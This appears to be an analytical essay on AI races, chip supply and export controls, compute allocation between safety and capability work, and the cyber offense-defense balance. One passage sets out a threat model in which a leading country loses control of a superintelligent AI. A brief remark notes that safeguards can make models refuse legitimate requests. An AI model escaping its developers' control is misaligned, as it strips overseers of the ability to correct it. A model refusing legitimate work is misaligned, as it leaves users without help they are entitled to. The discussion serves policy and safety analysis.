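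On this route, the leader can turn the pie into a fixed prize only by deliberately shrinking it for a time. That choice makes sense to a government that cares mainly about its share, but not to one that wants its citizens to be as rich as possible. It could also frighten the leader's allies. If 51 countries of equal size outgrew 49 others, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure the allies.

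A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage. But a country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of those resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. Expanding into space would then preserve its lead without increasing it.

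### Control of the market

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that AI companies can dominate their market as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. He told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that people had to join Facebook if their friends were on it, but one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT, and switching is relatively easy. In his view, the companies' valuations and spending fit a market where the winner takes most, but he thinks it far from certain that AI will become such a market.

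Furman also thinks the race has no finish line. He compares AI models to cars that can go 300, 400 and then 500 miles per hour. The difference matters to racing drivers but not to anyone else. Similarly, having the best model matters greatly for cybersecurity, espionage and some advanced research, while most people can increasingly use something much weaker. The comparison suits a chatbot better than a system that could run a whole company, because customers might pay much more for such a system if it made slightly fewer mistakes.

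Recent prices offer little evidence that the leading AI companies have locked in their lead. In July 2026, Moonshot was selling Kimi K3 for much less than competing American models, and Axios reported doubts about how long American companies could charge premium prices. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's tests at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08 per task, according to Huxiu. Better models had given American companies a price advantage, but they could lose it just as quickly. Companies behind the leaders can also attract investors. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January to about $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

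A company that drove out one competitor would soon face others. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes three frontier developers in the United States and dozens in China that take turns near the top. Open-weight models make competition even harder to eliminate, because customers can keep using a model even if its developer goes bankrupt.

Davidson considers how one company might overcome all this. It could automate its research, then buy most of the world's AI chips and lobby or sabotage its way to a monopoly. To outgrow the world, it would then need more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. If the company began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would pass that total in nine months. If doubling took a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just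 after AGI, it would need almost nine years, and its monopoly would probably not last that long. Davidson later came to see faster doubling as more plausible, but he still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world this way, partly because the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### Why a decisive prize could make racing self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. They also grant that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that these assumptions, which are needed to justify a race, also make it extremely dangerous.

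One danger is war, because a nuclear power would regard a project that could defeat its deterrent as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps using only conventional or cyber weapons in the hope of limiting the conflict. Better security would not remove the danger, because rivals who could no longer keep up by stealing the leader's research would have more reason to attack. Rivals might hold back if they expected to win the race themselves, but then they would be so close behind that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

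Even if the leading country avoided war, it could lose control of its own AI. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive lead requires very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control. If they did keep the system under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

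Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman see the race as a stag hunt, and they think verification could sustain restraint. They expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development, because such a project would need the largest data centers and no economy would yet depend on it.

Showing that building superintelligence is dangerous doesn't establish that it is worse than falling behind. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both results would be equally bad, the United States should build. If building could also start an equally disastrous war, the United States should hold back only if the chance of war is above about 11 percent, and Katzke and Futerman don't estimate that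 chance. They use the example to show how a government could reason its way into a race, and they think mutual restraint would be better than either option.

The timing of an attack is also uncertain. A rival that can see a large data center still can't easily tell whether the models inside are about to improve suddenly. It would have to attack on a suspicion and risk war, or wait and perhaps act too late. A government may also race even if its rivals don't yet understand the stakes, because it wants to be far ahead by the time they do.

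Inspectors could have more trouble than Katzke and Futerman expect, because a developer can sell a model for ordinary work and also use it to conduct AI research, as Anthropic does with Claude. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion while doubting that winning the race would give a decisive lead. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But unless racing changed what its rival did, a country would still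 do as well by racing as by holding back if the rival held back, and better by racing if the rival raced.

They argue that holding back would make a rival less likely to race, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of racing if a country races. With their final payoffs, the country should hold back if doing so would lower the rival's chance of racing below 40 percent. If racing while the rival holds back were still worth 4, because a decisive lead was more likely, that chance would have to fall below about 27 percent.

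## Compute: when one user's chips are another's loss

Countries and companies racing to build advanced AI want the same chips. A chip is a rival good because one developer's use of it keeps others from using it, unlike a non-rival good such as a published software fix, which any number of people can install. Manufacturers can make more chips, however, so whether compute is a fixed pie depends on how quickly they can increase production to meet new orders.

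### What limits the supply of chips

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints Nvidia's designs onto silicon wafers. TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS packaging to join the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data quickly. The finished chips need data centers with enough electricity. A shortage of any one of these inputs limits the total computing power available, however plentiful the others are.

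TSMC said on an October call with investors that it expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* ("TSMC Sees 'No Sign at All' of Slowing Chip Demand"). But its chairman, C. C. Wei, said on the same call that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高* ("TSMC's Quarterly Profit Hits a Record").

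The table lists some planned expansions. The factory dates come from Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) ("TSMC's Earnings Call"). The packaging figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). For 2027, they come from market rumors described in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

| Input | Expansion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer wafers | Annual output doubles | 2027 |
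| 3-nanometer wafers | Second Arizona factory starts production | Third quarter of 2027 |
| 3-nanometer wafers | Extra factory in Tainan, Taiwan, starts production | First half of 2028 |
| CoWoS packaging | From about 130,000 wafers a month to at least 200,000 | End of 2026 to 2027 |
| CoWoS packaging | 260,000 wafers a month | 2028 |

Packaging can expand fastest, though its equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. The extra Tainan factory, which TSMC announced in October 2026, will need more than a year to start production. TSMC's total capacity has grown by only about 5 to 9 percent a year, though most of the new capacity will now go to its most advanced processes. Some of the growth also takes capacity from older chips. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* quotes the company as saying that it was converting equipment from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer production.

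High-bandwidth memory involves a similar trade-off. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and they can make more by switching factories from ordinary memory. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. Until the companies build new factories, which usually takes years, more memory for AI means considerably less for phones and laptops.

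Electricity limits how many chips a data center can run, but TSMC considers chips the scarcer input. It says that demand exceeds supply even after allowing for power, data center construction and its customers' finances, and it has sent staff to the United States to check. TSMC was answering investors who feared that AI spending would slow, so it had a reason to stress strong demand. But it is also backing that judgment with $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026.

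Despite these limits, the total supply of chips is growing quickly. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from higher prices, so the number of chips may have grown more slowly. Nvidia has also raised its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments give suppliers a reason to expand.

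### Who gives up chips when a new buyer arrives

A new buyer gets some of its chips from extra production and the rest from existing buyers, who purchase less when the price rises. The share that comes from existing buyers is roughly

d/(s + d).

Here s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which manufacturers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. d is the size of existing buyers' demand elasticity, the percentage by which they cut their purchases after the same price rise.

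Suppose manufacturers sell 1 million chips a year and a new buyer wants 100,000, or 10 percent of the market. The price rises until extra output and cutbacks by other buyers together free up that 10 percent. The required rise is 10/(s + d) percent, where s is the percentage by which output grows, and d the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases, for each 1 percent increase in price. The table shows the result when d is 0.8.

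| Supply elasticity (s) | Price rise | Extra chips produced | Chips taken from existing buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 20,000 | 80,000 (80%) |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 50,000 | 50,000 (50%) |
| 2 | 3.6% | 71,000 | 29,000 (29%) |

These elasticities are illustrations rather than estimates for the AI chip market. The value of s also depends on how long manufacturers have to respond. Manufacturers with full factories can produce little more next month, so the chips for an urgent order would almost all have gone to other buyers. If the same buyer ordered three years ahead, TSMC could build a factory in time. Compute can therefore be close to a fixed pie this year but expand over a decade.

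The formula assumes that prices rise until demand matches supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC has considered raising its packaging prices by 20 percent, but it also decides how much capacity each customer gets. If its factories are full and its prices don't change, every chip it makes for a new buyer leaves one fewer for its other customers. TSMC says it doesn't favor any customer. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominate its advanced capacity, though Amazon's chip unit has recently obtained more.

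A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer chips. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging to fall in 2027 as AMD, a competitor, uses more. If Nvidia's share fell from 60 to 50 percent while monthly capacity rose from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers, its allocation would rise from 78,000 to 100,000 wafers.

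### Sales that displace nobody but strengthen a rival

A chip sale can change buyers' relative positions even if none of them ends up with fewer chips. Suppose the United States has 900 units of compute and China has 100, close to Parrack's estimate of a ninefold American advantage. If China then buys another 50 and the United States keeps its 900, the American advantage falls to sixfold.

| | United States | China | American advantage |
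|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 900 | 100 | 9 times |
| Manufacturers produce 50 extra units | 900 | 150 | 6 times |
| All 50 units come from American buyers | 850 | 150 | 5.7 times |

Most of the change in the two countries' relative position comes from China's gain, so a government that feared Chinese dominance should object to the sale almost as strongly even if Americans lost no chips. An American startup waiting for chips, by contrast, would care mainly about whether the sale left fewer for American buyers.

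Both effects also depend on what the buyer would otherwise have done. If China would have made 40 units itself but imports 50 instead, its total rises by only 10.

### How these tests apply to export controls

The GAIN AI Act, proposed in Congress in 2025, was mainly about foreign buyers displacing American ones. It would have required chipmakers to fill American orders for powerful processors before selling abroad, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. The rule would have covered sales to allies as well as rivals. Nvidia replied that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and expand the market for many American businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also argued against the bill, saying in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that American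 buyers faced no shortage and that the bill amounted to protectionism. Lawmakers reportedly dropped the proposal.

Nvidia's reply is too strong for the market of late 2026. Even with a supply elasticity of 2, about 29 percent of a new foreign buyer's chips would otherwise have gone to existing customers, some of them American. But a rule giving American buyers priority would move the shortage to foreign buyers without producing more chips, and chipmakers might expand less if they expected to sell less abroad. Nvidia's reply also doesn't address the concern that a foreign buyer might be a rival.

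In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip from its older Hopper generation, to China. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Commerce Department then wrote a displacement test into its rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials stopped presuming they should refuse such sales and began to review applications case by case. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

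Other conditions protect America's relative position. The policy covers only chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. This cap applies to each product separately, so if Americans had bought a million units each of two eligible chips, Chinese buyers could receive half a million of each.

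The displacement test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. TSMC makes the H200 with a version of its 5-nanometer process, so the chip doesn't directly use the 3-nanometer wafers that newer chips need. But it needs packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and an order could keep TSMC from converting older equipment. A strict official might reject nearly every sale during a shortage, but the official who oversees the Bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

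The displacement was probably small in any case. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its latest quarter. That was about 2 percent of its data center revenue. Even if all of those chips had been diverted from other customers, those customers would have lost only a small fraction of what Nvidia sold them.

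Nvidia has stopped these sales, and it assumes no data center chip revenue from China in its forecasts. The United States has also tightened the rules on computing outside China. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters need a license to supply a Chinese company's foreign offices. In November, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American technology companies could get exceptions. The new rule also makes it harder for data centers anywhere to rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC.

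The rental restrictions are about relative position. A data center in Malaysia might install as many chips if it served only Malaysian and American customers, so the rule might not free any chips for other buyers. But it would change which companies could use the data center's chips.

China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access to models through websites and apps. Copying a model doesn't take it away from anyone in China, so the controls can't be justified as a way to protect Chinese users' access. They could preserve a Chinese advantage or, as China's commerce ministry says, help prevent misuse.

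### Whether controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution

The case for export controls begins with China's shortage of compute. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl, says data suggest the controls have widened the gap in compute between the United States and China. The behavior of Chinese companies is stronger evidence that the chips matter. Megaspeed, which used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers in Southeast Asia, sold computing time there to Chinese technology giants. They would have had little reason to rent it if domestic chips were as good, cheap and plentiful as Nvidia's. The controls could explain America's large lead in compute and the recent growth of its lead in models, but so could American companies' spending.

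Opponents of export controls argue that these create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He argued that American companies could hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market when H200s began to reach ByteDance and Tencent in August.

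But Beijing also restricted imports. It approved H200 purchases case by case, and most of the chips Washington had licensed, reportedly up to 100,000 per company, had to stay outside mainland China. By November, Beijing was accepting fewer and fewer deliveries, according to Begeek's *Nvidia met fin à ses ventes de puces H200 en Chine* (2026). American controls may have persuaded China's government that it needed its own chips, and it didn't return to relying on imports when Washington lifted some of those controls. It may be too late to prevent substitution by selling more American chips.

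Even if controls speed up substitution, they preserve a lead for a while. Suppose China makes 40 units of compute a year. Without controls, it also imports 50 units a year and its own output grows by 20 percent annually. With controls, it imports nothing and its output grows by 50 percent annually.

| Year | Compute China adds with controls | Compute China adds without controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 98 |
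| 2 | 90 | 108 |
| 3 | 135 | 119 |
| 4 | 203 | 133 |

By the end of year 4, China has added more compute in total with the controls than without them. A government could therefore favor controls if it expects the race to be over within three years, but oppose them if it expects a long competition. Real controls can also slow the growth of domestic production, as the restrictions on working with TSMC are meant to do. If that growth were 30 percent a year instead of 50, China would still be adding less compute in year 4 with controls than without them.

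Substitution also affects the world's chip supply. A new Chinese factory adds to it without taking chips from TSMC's customers, so a policy that strengthens a rival could ease the shortage for everyone else.

### Safety and capability work inside a developer

Developers face a similar choice when they divide compute among their own projects. A lab can use a chip to serve customers, build stronger models or make models safer, but not all three at once. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool".

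OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve part of that pool. In July 2023, as Gan notes, it pledged a fifth of the compute it had obtained so far to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share would have shrunk as the company acquired more compute, because the pledge covered only what it had in 2023. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of its original stock would equal 1.25 percent of its stock four years later.

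Gan writes that one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers, but that share includes both safety and capability work. Gan assumes that a hypothetical lab devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Bengio and other researchers proposed in 2024 that developers devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

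The number of chips is fixed at any moment, but moving them between uses can change the total benefit. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. Moving 5 percent of the lab's compute from capability research to safety would therefore slow capability research by about 5 percent and double the compute for safety. Safety findings are also non-rival. If researchers publish a better way to detect deception, other developers can use it without repeating the experiments.

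Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety. Taking it from customers immediately reduces the services they receive. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which research compute becomes available to customers. In the main version of the model, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss if customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of the compute once that research ends. A developer that already devotes more than about 64 percent to capability research should take it from there regardless of what customers would receive later, because moving each percentage point causes little delay. Gan treats the 73 percent in the published accounts as a sign that a real lab could be in this position.

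In Gan's scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, shifting compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. In a scenario with a 25 percent chance at full speed, it falls to 14 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. Safety work is most useful early because what researchers learn reduces the danger in every later month. Gan assumes the starting risks, so these results are better evidence about when to do safety work than about how much danger it would remove.

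Some safety work also improves performance. Training models with human feedback, a technique that alignment researchers helped develop, made chatbots much more useful. But safety tests can delay a release, and safeguards can make a model refuse legitimate requests. The overlap between safety and product research also makes it difficult to enforce a fixed share of compute for safety, because a lab could count research as safety work even if it mainly improves its products.

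### How the price of compute affects safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what happens to safety when compute becomes cheaper or more expensive. In their model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance is

p = B × (compute for performance)^β,

and its safety is

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^−θ.

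A and B measure how productive a developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The parameter θ measures how much performance reduces safety. If θ is positive, more powerful systems are harder to make safe. If it is negative, performance and safety support each other, as they might for self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are safe.

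A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster that harms all of them. The winner receives a prize of 1 only if there is no disaster.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and two developers each have an s of 4. Each then has an 80 percent chance of not causing a disaster, and there is a 64 percent chance that neither does. Cheaper compute then lets both use four times as much for each purpose.

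| θ | New value of s | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 44% |

A growing supply of chips can therefore make everyone safer or less safe. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and his co-authors cite evidence that harmless language models improve with size much as helpful ones do, but this evidence comes from models much weaker than today's.

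They also consider giving one developer cheaper compute than its competitor. A very large subsidy makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the competitor can barely compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes developers care about performance only as a way to win, so a company that would earn more from a better system even without competitors might not become so careful.

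Subsidizing the more careful developer can backfire too. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidize a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its competitor does. If their views differ only slightly, or if either developer can cause a disaster, the subsidy may encourage the competitor to cut corners. Jensen and his co-authors tested these claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values rather than proving them, so there could be exceptions.

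Export controls make compute more expensive for one side. In the model, this usually lowers the risk of disaster when θ is high enough, because the restricted side cuts performance more than safety. But each developer in the model has only one source of compute, so the model doesn't cover a country that responds to a higher price by building its own chip industry.

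## Attack and defense: contests that shrink or protect the total

Governments restrict a rival's access to chips partly because they fear how the rival might use them in an attack. The losses from an attack are usually larger than the gains, so it shrinks the total, even though it can look like a fixed pie because the attacker takes something from the victim. The table gives illustrative gains and losses, in millions of dollars, from an attack in which criminals break into a hospital's computer network and collect a $2 million ransom.

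| | Criminals | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Spending on the attack and on security | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Repairs and canceled treatment | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | +1.5 | −8 | −6.5 |

Only the ransom is zero-sum. Spending on security can also help people outside the fight. If the hospital pays an engineer to fix a flaw in software that a thousand other hospitals use, they can all install the fix.

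### How much of the prize a contest uses up

Economists often model a fight as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth V, side 1 spends x and side 2 spends y, side 1 can expect

V × x/(x + y) − x.

One more dollar of spending raises side 1's expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)² dollars, so side 1 stops spending more when that amount falls to $1. Side 2 does the same, so the two sides spend equal amounts. The condition then becomes V/(4x) = 1, which means each side spends V/4. For a prize of $100 million, each spends $25 million. Each has an even chance of winning, just as it would if both had spent $1 million, but together they have spent half the value of the prize.

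The waste grows in proportion to the prize. If AI raised the prize to $1 billion, each side would spend $250 million. Both would be richer than before, but together they would still use up half the prize. Growth alone therefore doesn't end the conflict.

The waste also depends on how strongly effort affects the result. If side 1's chance of winning is x^m/(x^m + y^m), each side spends mV/4 for any m up to 2. Together, the two sides spend a quarter of the prize when m is 0.5, where luck matters more, and all of it when m is 2.

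### What reduces the waste

Secure property leaves less to fight over. If laws, locks or geography put 80 percent of the prize beyond either side's reach, the two sides compete for the remaining 20 percent. Each spends 5 percent of the prize's value, so the contest uses up 10 percent of it, compared with 50 percent when the whole prize can be taken. Growth therefore promotes peace more when the new wealth is hard to seize. A trained AI model is easier to seize than the skills of a country's workforce, because it is a file that a thief can copy.

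Better defense can also help. Suppose an attacker and a defender compete for something worth V to each, and a dollar of defense is k times as effective as a dollar of attack. The attacker then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + k), and each side spends kV/(1 + k)².

| Effect of defense per dollar (k) | Attacker's chance | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 18% of V |
| 1/4 | 80% | 32% of V |
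| 1 | 50% | 50% of V |
| 4 | 20% | 32% of V |
| 9 | 10% | 18% of V |

Spending is low at both ends of the table, because the attacker is unlikely to win when k is 9 and the defender is unlikely to win when k is 1/9. Low spending on security therefore doesn't show that people are safe.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, study two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because in that case they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less costly.

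*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the common recommendation that governments should try to shift the balance toward defense, whichever side it favors now. But in Bressler's model, a small shift toward defense could leave both states worse off if offense started with a very large advantage. This exception probably matters less for cybercrime, where attacks are already constant and a successful defense doesn't make the next attack more destructive.

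An agreement can reduce the waste if each side believes the other will keep it. If two sides spent nothing and split a prize of 100, each would get 50. But if one side spends nothing, the other can win the whole prize with almost no effort, so an agreement to spend nothing is more fragile than one that limits spending.

| Limit for each side | Payoff if both comply | Best payoff from cheating | Gain from cheating |
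|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (no agreement) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 2 |
| 9 | 41 | 49 | 8 |
| 4 | 46 | 64 | 18 |

A limit of 16 achieves more than a third of the possible savings while leaving little to gain from cheating. Stricter limits save more but increase the gain from cheating, so they need better inspection or heavier penalties.

### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up in a wasteful contest even if neither wants anything the other has. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem he calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its imports, but the same navy could threaten any other country's coast, colonies and trade.

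Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain, only Russia, or both built one. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but that was still preferable to letting Russia build alone, so the memo favored building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

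How severe the dilemma is depends on whether defense has the advantage over offense and whether countries can distinguish defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

| | Countries can tell defense from offense | Countries can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage | Each can protect itself cheaply without alarming the other | Arming causes some alarm, but both can still be fairly safe |
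| Offense has the advantage | A peaceful country can show its intentions, but protecting itself is expensive | Peaceful countries must arm like aggressors and may have reason to strike first |

Offense can have the advantage in cost, timing or both. The relative cost of attack and defense mainly affects arms races. Suppose $1 spent on defense offsets $2 of the rival's weapons, but neither country can tell what the other's weapons are for, so each responds to any increase. If country A adds $100 million of weapons, country B can restore its safety with $50 million. A then adds $25 million, and the increases shrink until the two have spent about $200 million in total. If it takes $2 to offset $1, the responses are $200 million, $400 million and so on, and the race ends only when one country runs out of money or gives up.

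A crisis is more dangerous when striking first brings an advantage. In 1914 European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and believed that the first army to attack could gain an insurmountable advantage. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected fleets in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself when the war began. The same governments were hostile on land and at sea, so their beliefs about the offense-defense balance probably explain much of the difference between the armies and the navies.

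A good defense can also make cooperation less risky. In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter who got nothing if deserted needed to be at least 75 percent sure that the other hunter would cooperate. If the deserted hunter got 2 instead, 50 percent would be enough. Similarly, a country that could survive being cheated could accept an agreement with weaker evidence that its rival would comply.

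Countries may still disagree about what a defensive policy reveals. Some realists think a state can show peaceful intentions by choosing defensive forces. But Blagden (2021) notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that others think this is bound to fail because aggressors have reasons to hide their plans.

AI models that find software flaws are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because their owner could use them to repair the flaws or to exploit them. How the owner uses them says more about its intent. Publishing a repair is a credible signal of defensive intent, because the publisher can no longer use the flaw against anyone who installs the repair.

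### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

AI could make attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who benefits when both increase their investment equally. They compare the problem to walling off a border. A wall along half the border does little, because an attacker can go around, but doubling its length closes the gap. Investment by both sides can therefore favor offense at first and defense later, a pattern they call OD-scaling.

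They apply this reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has discovered but the defenders have not. Suppose a system has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, with neither number above N. If the searches are independent, defenders have missed any particular flaw with probability (N − D)/N. The expected number of flaws known only to attackers is therefore

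A × (N − D)/N.

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers can expect to find 9 that the defenders missed. If each finds 50, they can expect 25. If each finds 90, they can expect 9 again, because the defenders have missed only 10.

The model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once defenders find it. In practice, an organization may not repair it in time. The table extends the calculation to cases where defenders repair only some of the flaws they find.

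| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if defenders repair all | If they repair 80% | If they repair 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they discover, better search tools always give attackers more usable flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related criticism of the original result, arguing that it matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. Companies that install updates late could suffer more attacks even as software makers find and repair more flaws than ever.

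The independence assumption may understate defenders' strength. If both sides instead used the same tool and found exactly the same flaws, attackers would have no zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by automated tools may overlap more than those found by human researchers. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, which would make defenders' searches nearly useless. His conclusion holds in the model when both sides find few flaws, but not when defenders can find most of them.

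The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the period. If companies use AI to write more software, N could grow as fast as defenders reduce it. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defense would clearly benefit in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. They think the same pattern could apply to defense against drone swarms, but probably not to missile defense.

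### Attacks and repairs in 2026

Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, with no comparable rise in attacks. David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, nevertheless warned that AI would help attackers more in the short term, because defenders could not yet rely on autonomous systems. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent could mistakenly shut down the network it was protecting.

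On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, and had become faster, more persistent and more thorough. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

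These findings support the worry about unrepaired flaws more than the view that attackers have an unbeatable advantage. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. The agency sees the incidents that organizations report, so its evidence covers unnoticed attacks less well. Martin's account includes no figures from the agency, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

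A week later the NCSC issued a more serious warning. Two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The attacks seen in November may therefore understate what well-resourced attackers can now do. The NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install urgent security updates within hours.

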